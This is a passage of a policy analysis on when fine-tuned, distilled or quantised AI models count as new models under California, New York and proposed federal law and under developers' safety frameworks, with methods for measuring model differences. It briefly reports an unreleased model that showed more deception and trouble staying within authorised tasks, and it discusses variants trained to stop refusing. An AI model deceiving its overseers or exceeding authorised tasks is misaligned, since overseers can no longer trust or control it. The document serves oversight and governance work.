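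The word "other" may imply that fine-tuning counts only if it is material too, and the law doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether small changes count. This matters little for the total, since a light fine-tune adds almost nothing to it.

Because a fine-tune inherits the original model's compute total, every fine-tune of a frontier model is also a frontier model, however small the change. The definition therefore can't distinguish one frontier model from another. A separate provision requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is the same in both cases, so it makes little difference which the developer calls its product. Whether a modification is substantial or minor matters more, because only a substantial one requires a report. SB 53 doesn't specify when a modification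 becomes substantial, either by amount of compute or by change in test scores.

Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a derivative counts as a new model. Two companies could make the same fine-tune and reach opposite conclusions, and both could be following the law. One advantage over a compute limit is that a developer can choose a criterion based on what the model can do, but it can also choose a vague criterion.

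The law is clearer about companies that modify someone else's model. In the codified text published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition. This most naturally means that the company must itself use more than 10²⁶ operations. A start-up that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune an open frontier model would then not be a frontier developer. California's threshold equals Europe's for an original model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP, but California's stays at 10²⁶ however much compute the original took.

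California can't easily adjust these definitions. Late amendments removed the attorney general's power to use regulations to change which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's technology department will send the Legislature recommendations every year.

### New York added distilled models and then removed them

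The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, originally counted a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. A model distilled from one of these also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million. At that rate, $5 million buys about 5×10²⁴ operations, so a distilled model needed only about a twentieth as much compute as other models to be covered.

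The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This wording had several holes:

- A student as large as its teacher was not covered. The specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into V4-Pro, for example, were not larger than V4-Pro.
- A student that matched its teacher only in biology might not have had "similar" capabilities overall.
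- The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute, so a student's student was not covered.
- The duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models. A small company that distilled somebody else's model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model but owed nothing.

The clause would still have reached the most important case, in which a leading developer distils its own largest model into a cheaper product.

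Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes, signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the law with California's.

The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not mention distillation. It copies California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including the rule that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it. A distilled student is now a frontier model only if its own training exceeds that threshold. The amended law also uses the phrase "substantially modified version" without defining it, but a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has the power to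 make rules implementing the law and could supply a definition.

The table applies these texts to a model trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP whose developer makes four derivatives of it.

| Derivative | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE bill passed in 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Covered model derivative | No rule on modifications | Frontier model; new report only if "substantially modified" |
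| Fine-tune with 2×10²⁵ FLOP | Covered model derivative | No rule on modifications | Frontier model; new report only if "substantially modified" |
| Fine-tune with 5×10²⁵ FLOP | Covered model in its own right | No rule on modifications | Frontier model; new report only if "substantially modified" |
| Smaller student trained with 10²⁵ FLOP | Probably neither | Frontier model, if about as capable as its teacher | Not a frontier model |

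Whether SB 1047 covered a student model trained by distillation is open to dispute. Pistillo and Villalobos think the clause on changes other than fine-tuning could have included distillation. However, that clause covered only "a copy of a covered model", and a student trained from random weights isn't a copy of another model.

### How a capable derivative can stay below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before SB 53 and the RAISE Act existed. They examined SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their argument applies to any law that uses a compute threshold. Such thresholds work because more training usually produces a more capable model. If a developer can get the same capabilities with less training compute, it can stay below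 the threshold with a model that the law was meant to cover.

A developer with a model just below the compute threshold may want a better one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but the developer can instead continue training the old one on general data and argue that the extra compute is only fine-tuning.

Pistillo and Villalobos don't want to count all fine-tuning, because it typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute and is extremely common. (They found more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face.) They would count it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute, in one step or in total. This figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a model's prediction error. They estimate that an improvement of about 2 per cent in the error is large enough to distinguish from noise. If error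 falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the necessary increase is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they round up. One weakness of the calculation is that the exponent describes only the part of the error that training can remove, so a 2 per cent fall in the total error would take considerably more compute. The formula also assumes that the new data resembles the old. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method called UL2R, which greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of its pre-training compute.

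SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act close most of this loophole by counting all later training, however small. As in Europe, a gap remains when two companies split the training, because the total can exceed 10²⁶ operations even if neither company has used that much itself.

**Distillation and other reuse.** Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an old model to help train a new one can save up to about 90 per cent of the compute. They include two reinforcement learning methods. In kickstarting, existing agents guide a student that may eventually surpass them. In one experiment, the student needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In reincarnation, a new agent starts from earlier agents' work, which saved a factor of 10 to 15 when matching their performance but only 2 to 5 when exceeding it.

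The tenfold figure is less well supported for language models. Several of the examples, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, show that students can be small but not that they are equally capable. In the one comparison plotted at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

Regulators should worry most about the "incognito" teacher, a model that a developer trains above the threshold and never releases, selling only a student model that falls below it. One proposed remedy is to regulate every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. New York's original clause was a version of the first remedy, with a minimum cost, and its removal reopened the gap. Under the current definitions, the unreleased teacher is a frontier model, but the student that customers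 receive is not.

The first remedy seems better because it doesn't require an uncertain estimate of the savings, though it does require a record of each student's lineage.

A developer can also expand a model by building a larger one around its weights and training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this saved 20 to 76 per cent of training compute in published experiments, and they suggest a threshold of 5×10²⁵ operations for expanded models, or 2×10²⁵ to be cautious. The state laws probably add the smaller model's compute to the total, because expansion would count as modifying a "preceding foundation model", but they don't adjust for the savings.

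**More compute per answer.** Finally, a developer can leave the weights unchanged and run the model longer on each request. The paper estimates that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and it proposes adding that equivalent amount to the training total. This method creates no derivative, and the paper acknowledges that high running costs limit its use.

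All these corrections convert a training method into the ordinary training compute it replaces. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that the conversion rates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. An early draft of SB 1047 used performance directly and included models expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model that could be trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have covered an efficient student model, but only if somebody could predict or measure its performance.

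### The proposed federal definition

Congress has considered a national definition in 2026 but does not appear to have adopted one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two committees on 23 July, and in September LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action.

The bill repeats the 10²⁶ threshold and counts later training toward it, in almost the same words as California's law. Unlike the state laws, it defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, if that change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature, and letting customers fine-tune the model in a new way.

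This definition suits changes in how a model is deployed better than changes to the model itself. If a developer replaces the weights behind an existing product with a more dangerous fine-tune, the deployment may look unchanged. The definition is also partly circular, since a developer has to know whether a change calls for a risk assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. It also conflicts with the bill's rule for counting compute. That rule includes compute for any "other substantial modification", but releasing a model's weights takes no training.

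A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. These criteria could clarify the definition, but a regulation generally can't override the statute, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. The under secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which rules out most of the remedies Pistillo and Villalobos propose.

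The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as examples of the state rules the bill is meant to displace. If the bill passed in this form, a federal regulator would decide which fine-tunes need a new report, a decision now left to each developer's own framework.

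## When developers' own policies call for a new assessment

The safety frameworks that California now requires from large developers began as voluntary policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. In these policies, companies name abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and explain how they will test for them and what they will do if a model has them.

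Because the weights keep changing, each policy needs a trigger, a rule for when the old result no longer covers the current model. These triggers are the closest existing equivalent to a capability-based cutoff between models, although crossing one leads to a new assessment and doesn't necessarily mean the company counts the model as new.

### Compute multiples and months

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all first tied new assessments to increases in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase, and also after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which can improve a model while adding very little compute. Anthropic started with a fourfold increase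 and a three-month interval. In October 2024 it kept the fourfold threshold but changed the interval to six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Effective compute has two factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. The training logs show the increase in compute, but measuring the efficiency gain requires an experiment. Researchers can train small models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same prediction error. They can also fit a scaling law to the old method and work out how much compute it would have needed to match the new model.

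The second approach depends heavily on the fitted curve. If error falls with compute to the power of 0.15, the exponent that Pistillo and Villalobos used, then a fourfold increase lowers the error by about 19 per cent:

1 − 4^(−0.15) ≈ 0.19

With an exponent of 0.10, the same 19 per cent fall would mean an eightfold increase. Two competent teams could therefore disagree about whether the same model had passed the threshold. Prediction error is also a poor measure of what post-training adds, because post-training can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

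The attraction of a ratio is that it triggers rarely. The number of triggers is the whole-number part of:

log(final compute / initial compute) / log(multiple)

A rule that calls for a new assessment each time effective compute grows fourfold would trigger three times between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, at 4×10²⁵, 1.6×10²⁶ and 6.4×10²⁶. A twofold rule would trigger six times and a sixfold rule twice. If algorithms also became ten times as efficient over the same period, effective compute would grow a thousandfold. The fourfold rule would still trigger only four times, while the developer would save thousands of checkpoints.

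In practice, the time limit may have mattered more than the compute multiple. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so both the three-month and the six-month limits would expire first.

Anthropic's early policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that passed its tests would stay below the dangerous level even with six times as much effective compute. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The margin was important because Anthropic couldn't have kept that commitment if a test came too late.

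### Why the companies dropped the fixed multiples

The time limit caused problems first. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days after the three-month deadline. The delay made little difference to safety, but Anthropic found that the short interval led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods, so it doubled the interval.

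Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer's sixfold margin, and it couldn't confidently predict with its techniques what a model would be able to do with six times the effective compute. The October 2024 version of its policy replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect capabilities.

A complete rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026 then removed the fourfold and six-month triggers. Anthropic's main argument was that it should no longer commit to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did, because if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace of development. Without that commitment, the policy depended less on precisely timed tests, though the timing still matters to anyone relying on the results.

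The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a reason against using any compute multiple to decide when a new assessment is due. OpenAI was releasing better models more often because advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It responded with evaluations it can run quickly on each release, plus occasional deeper studies to check that the quick ones still work.

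### The triggers in force in late 2026

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit procedure. Version 3.1, published in April, is the newest listed in the company's *Frontier safety*. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, the company carries out a "critical capability assessment", which compares the model's abilities with levels at which it could contribute to severe harm. After later post-training runs, the company makes a comparison that takes fewer resources on various checkpoints, looking at their origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks.

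A later version needs another full assessment before external release if it meets two conditions:

- "the model has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance";
- Google DeepMind believes that this increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

The company sensibly compares each version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. If ten successive versions each improved by 2 per cent, the tenth would be 22 per cent better than that checkpoint, but comparing each version only with its predecessor would never show a gain of more than 2 per cent.

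Passing this test doesn't make the version a new model. Google DeepMind treats checkpoints and versions as one model "if their base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run", which is close to the European Commission's rule of one model per pre-training run. The company counts models by their origin but uses capabilities to decide whether a version needs testing. A registry can do the same if it gives each version its own record and links it to the assessment that covers it.

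The weak point is the word "material", which has no numerical definition. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the newsletter frontierrisk considers the update an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Outsiders could check a numerical threshold more easily, but no single benchmark score would suit biology, hacking and manipulation equally well.

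Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It combines a calendar with a judgement about capability or risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between these reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

- it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
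- it determines that an internally deployed model could pose risks, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, that "significantly exceed those of all models" already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so a minor update can share an assessment with its predecessor. This rule is useful for a registry because it leaves a written reason that somebody can re-examine when a later test gives a surprising result.

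OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases. Under the Preparedness Framework, it measures the most dangerous capabilities "during each covered deployment" and also runs evaluations during development. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its duties under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company also follows the Code's rules on when to update its reports, including the six-monthly review.

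OpenAI's triggers may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no new version appears to be public yet.

### What each kind of trigger misses

The table compares Anthropic's former fourfold rule, a fixed six-month interval, and a judgement about capability like Google DeepMind's, each as if a company used it alone.

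| Change since the last assessment | Fourfold effective compute | Six months | Judged increase in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-training run with five times the compute | New assessment | New assessment when the period ends | New assessment if capabilities rise enough |
| Small fine-tune that adds a dangerous skill | None | New assessment, perhaps months late | New assessment if the quick tests cover that skill |
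| Small fine-tune that removes refusals | None | New assessment, perhaps months late | None, if abilities stay the same |
| No change | None | Unnecessary assessment | None |

The compute multiple's one large advantage is that a developer can calculate, before training starts, roughly when it will apply. This makes it useful as a warning that a large jump is coming. It is nearly useless for deciding which fine-tunes matter, because a fine-tune that uses 1 per cent of the original compute raises the total by a factor of only 1.01, whatever it teaches the model.

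A time limit ensures a new assessment when small improvements add up slowly, including those that nobody thought worth reporting. It also limits how old an assessment can get, which is probably why Anthropic and the EU's Code have both kept one for their reports. A time limit alone is too slow, since a developer can produce dozens of fine-tunes in six months and release any of them in the first week.

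Measuring capability directly addresses the right question, but a developer has to run some tests before it can decide whether a new assessment is needed. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks and light versions of its dangerous-capability tests as a filter. This saves effort as long as the filter is sensitive to the skill that changed. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of virology data might leave general benchmark scores unchanged, so the filter would have to include biology tests.

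The third row of the table shows a different weakness. Read literally, Google DeepMind's first condition would not apply to a fine-tune that only removes refusals, because the model has no new capability and performs no better. The company's separate review of its safeguards might catch the change. Anthropic's trigger for public models also depends on greater capability, but its trigger for internal models depends on greater risk, so it can also cover worse behaviour. The EU's Code explicitly includes changes in a model's tendencies, which seems the better rule.

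OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a change in a model's behaviour should trigger a new assessment. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company that repeated its safety tests only when a model's abilities increased could have missed both problems.

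### Models that stay inside the company

GPT-6.1 Astra also shows why an unreleased model can need its own registry entry. OpenAI rejected it for release but approved another version of Astra. If both versions came from the same pre-training run, the European Commission and Google DeepMind would count them as one model. A registry with a single record for the whole run could not show OpenAI's separate decisions.

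An unreleased model may also be in heavy use. Anthropic disclosed one, called "Model 2", in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used it "heavily" internally, along with Mythos 5, for coding and agentic work, and saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. A list of released models would have left out Model 2, the stronger of the two on this test.

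The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covers the company's other models in a short separate section. Anthropic's policy requires a report to cover an internal model when its risks significantly exceed those in a previous report. This requirement applies at least to "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research".

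The policy still leaves room for delay, because the 30-day period for a separate analysis starts when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, and there is no deadline for making that determination after internal use begins. Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, and its next Risk Report must cover its earlier decisions to deploy qualifying models internally. The review matters more for safety, because a model with access to the company's code could do damage long before a report appears.

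Most experimental models never reach this point. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. The Risk Reports don't cover an exploratory version that staff only test and never use for work. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2.2, was broader because it set conditions under which the company could "deploy or store" a model. Including stored models was a reasonable precaution, because their weights can be stolen even if nobody is using them.

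Google DeepMind separates internal uses by risk. Its safeguards against misuse by customers apply only to external deployment. For models that reach its thresholds on AI research or misalignment, the company must also find the remaining risk acceptable before "high-risk internal deployments", such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. An internal writing assistant would presumably not count as high-risk, even if it ran on the same weights. The registry would therefore also have to record what employees use each checkpoint for.

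Under OpenAI's rules, a model with High cybersecurity capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, while the Critical level applies "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this after further evaluations, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. If the policy had covered only released models, OpenAI could have delayed that finding until just before launch.

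More models may now stay unreleased for longer. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Development and internal use can continue during such a pause, but triggers based on general release would rarely apply, so most new assessments would have to come from triggers for internal models.

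**Early versions sent to testers.** Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. This makes sense for a short trial, but the early version can differ from the one the company finally assesses. Developers sometimes publish test results for several checkpoints of one model, which helps only if readers can tell which checkpoint the testers had.

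**Variants without refusals.** Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's policy specifically requires a new assessment when the company trains a variant to stop refusing. Both address such variants indirectly, as an access issue. Google DeepMind protects weights partly because a thief could remove the safeguards, and it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by its own staff. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers consider internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. Access control is the right main defence, but it works only if the registry marks which files lack safeguards.

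One model can have several names. Anthropic's (2026) system card covers both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describing them as "two configurations of a new large language model". Counting product names would give two models. A registry can follow Anthropic and count one, as long as it records the two configurations separately.

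## Measuring how far a derivative differs from its original

Google DeepMind's "material" increase in performance and California's "substantially modified version" have no numerical definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed a way to measure the difference for the EU: test the original and the derivative, calculate how much they differ, and treat the derivative as new if the difference exceeds a threshold. The Commission's guidelines use compute instead, but a developer can still apply the method in its own registry.

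A developer can measure the difference directly by comparing either the two models' general levels of ability or their answers to the same questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider estimating the change from facts about the modification, such as the compute it used.

### The distance between capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores for broad areas of ability. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion report by the same four researchers, uses four areas: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

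The scores come from ADeLe, a set of 16,108 benchmark questions introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A language model rated each question's demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". To find a model's level in reasoning, an evaluator groups the questions by how much reasoning they demand, leaving out those that demand more of another ability than of reasoning. The model's level is the reasoning demand at which it gets half the questions right. If it answers 70 per cent correctly at level 3 and 30 per cent at level 4, its level is about 3.5.

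Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and measures both profiles:

| Area | Original | Derivative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Comprehension and expression | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 4.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 |

The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest single change:

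L1 = 0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.2

L∞ = max(0.4, 0, 0, 0.8) = 0.8

In Burden and colleagues' results for older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 3.90 across the four areas and its reasoning model o1 averaged 5.33, so the L1 distance between them is at least 4 × 1.43 ≈ 5.7. The derivative in the table differs from its original by about a fifth of that. But Meta's Llama models with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters averaged 3.63 and 3.73, a difference of only 0.1. Two separately named models can therefore have very similar averages, and a short distance doesn't show that one model came from the other.

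Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts every change and adds up over successive modifications as long as no score reverses direction. If five updates each raise the reasoning score by 0.3, the steps sum to 1.5, and the last version is also 1.5 away from the original. If one update raises a score by 0.8 and the next lowers it by 0.8, the steps sum to 1.6 even though the model is back where it started.

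A developer should measure each version against the original, for the same reason that Google DeepMind compares versions with the last fully assessed one. With a threshold of 1.0, none of the five updates would count as a new model if each were compared with the version before it, even though the last version differs from the original by well over 1.0. Adding up the differences between successive versions would correctly count the last version as a new model, but it would also wrongly flag the model that returned to its starting point.

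L∞ distance, the largest single change, is worth calculating because it takes no extra testing. Four gains of 0.25 and one gain of 1.0 have the same L1 distance, but the one large gain has a larger L∞ distance and is more likely to invalidate an old safety assessment.

A bigger weakness is that the four-area profile includes none of ADeLe's five knowledge scales. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only a minor loss of sensitivity from the shorter list. That may be true for judging whether a model is general-purpose, but a fine-tune that taught a model a great deal of virology might barely change its profile. A developer concerned about dangerous knowledge should add the knowledge scales or, better, specific tests for it.

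### Agreement on individual answers

The other direct method gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree. Simple agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

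CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

**Observed agreement** is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products.

**Expected agreement** is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree:

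expected agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × 1/(k − 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first part covers agreement on the right answer. The second covers cases where both models are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. (If the number of options varies, the evaluator averages 1/(k − 1) over the questions.)

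The denominator is the maximum possible agreement minus the expected agreement, so CAPA is the share of that possible extra agreement that the models actually show. It is 0 for unrelated models, approaches 1 for models that confidently make the same choices, and is negative for models that agree less than expected by chance.

Suppose an original and its derivative each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90 per cent of the time. If the evaluator has only their final answers, each chosen option gets a probability of 1, so:

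expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

CAPA = (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71

If both models were 90 per cent accurate, the same observed agreement would give a CAPA of only about 0.46, because more of the agreement would come from both being right.

Using probabilities makes CAPA more informative but makes a fixed threshold harder to set. Goel and colleagues prove that the score always stays below 1, even for a model compared with itself. For example, suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every four-option question and divides the rest evenly among the other three. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.8² + 3 × (0.2/3)² ≈ 0.653, which equals the expected agreement, so its CAPA is 0. Real models won't usually score this low, because they are more confident on some questions than others, but a developer should still compare the original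 with itself first and use that score as the reference for judging derivatives.

The best evidence that CAPA measures something useful comes from a study of a different problem, in which Goel and colleagues had nine language models grade other models' answers. The graders favoured models that were similar to themselves by CAPA, even after controlling for accuracy. This shows that CAPA picks up real similarity, but it does not establish what score should make a derivative a new model. The result also suggests that using the original model to grade its derivatives is risky, because a derivative could lose marks for answering differently, even if its answers are no worse.

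### Why the two methods can disagree

A profile records how many questions a model gets right at each level of difficulty, while CAPA depends on which questions it gets right. Two unrelated models could each get 60 per cent right at a given level by answering different questions correctly. Their profiles would match at that level, but their CAPA would be about 0.

A derivative's capability score can also rise while its answers stay similar to the original's. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, 100 are at level 4, and the original gets 30 of those right. The derivative gets those 30 and another 40 right, and its other answers are identical to the original's. If overall accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, CAPA is still about 0.87. The derivative's capability score goes up because it now succeeds on most level-4 questions.

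Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because profiles capture broad changes and depend less on the choice of benchmark. They consider CAPA better for narrow changes, since an evaluator can choose questions from one field. For a registry, the two methods complement each other. A low CAPA with an unchanged profile is a reason for the developer to look at the changed answers, and a higher profile score is a reason to repeat its dangerous-capability tests.

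### Estimating the change from the modification

Both methods require a finished derivative and a lot of testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also consider proxies, which are facts about the modification that might predict its effect:

- how much it cost and how much compute it used;
- how much data it used, and how varied the data was;
- how strong it was, for example how many parameters it changed or to how many bits it rounded the weights.

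A proxy that is useful for one type of modification may be useless for another. For example, the number of training tokens helps describe a fine-tune but not ordinary quantisation, which involves no training. Fine-tuning methods also differ in how much they change a model for the same compute. Adding a skill is much harder than removing one, so a small amount of compute might do little to improve a model's mathematical ability but be enough to damage it.

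Pacchiardi and colleagues propose five steps for finding out whether a proxy works for a given method:

1. Choose the quantities that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each original's profile and its derivative's.
5. If the quantities predict the distance well enough, convert the threshold for behaviour into a threshold for the proxy.

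Their example is to quantise GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits. Suppose the threshold were an L1 distance of 1.0, and every 6-bit copy was less than 0.3 from its original, while the 4-bit copies were between 0.5 and 1.5 from theirs. The developer could then record 6-bit copies as versions without testing each one, but would have to test every 4-bit copy.

This is a good plan, but the report contains no results from it. The three example models are also small and old, so a developer would need to repeat the experiments on models closer to its own. The Commission's one-third criterion uses compute as a proxy, and nobody has publicly calibrated it in this way.

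Pacchiardi and colleagues see the threshold for calling a model new as a policy choice, so they don't specify a distance or CAPA value. They add that choosing one may require data they didn't have on how many modified models each threshold would affect. A large developer has such data for its own models. It could measure the distances for last year's derivatives, check which ones needed a different safety conclusion, and choose a threshold low enough to include them. If no threshold separates them from the rest, the profile measures the wrong things for that purpose.

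### How much of a difference is noise

Two models can get different scores by luck, because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions and a model may answer the same question differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the uncertainty. For two models that each score about 60 per cent on 500 questions:

standard error of one score = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

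standard error of the difference = √(0.022² + 0.022²) ≈ 0.031

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.031 ≈ 0.06

The difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way. If the original scores 60 per cent and the derivative 64, the developer can't tell from these totals whether the derivative is better. Reducing the margin to one point by comparing totals would take about 18,000 questions.

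An easier improvement is to compare the models question by question. Related models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. That reduces the 6-point margin to about 4.3 points.

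Averaging several answers to each question also makes differences easier to detect, especially between closely related models. Wang examined two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using a coding benchmark of 500 tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from variation in the models' answers. Averaging 36 answers per task could let a developer detect differences about a quarter as large as those detectable with one answer. Collecting that many answers is expensive for long coding tasks but reasonable for short questions.

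Adding questions improves precision less if the questions resemble each other. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

Noise also inflates profile distances, because L1 distance adds up absolute differences, so errors can't cancel. If each of the four scores has an independent standard error of 0.1, two measurements of the same unchanged model will be about 0.45 apart on average. A distance of 1.2 is then probably real, but a distance of 0.5 could easily be noise. If a developer tests 100 unchanged checkpoints at the usual 95 per cent level, about five will appear to have changed. The developer should retest those on new questions before giving them their own entries.

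### Changes in what a model tends to do

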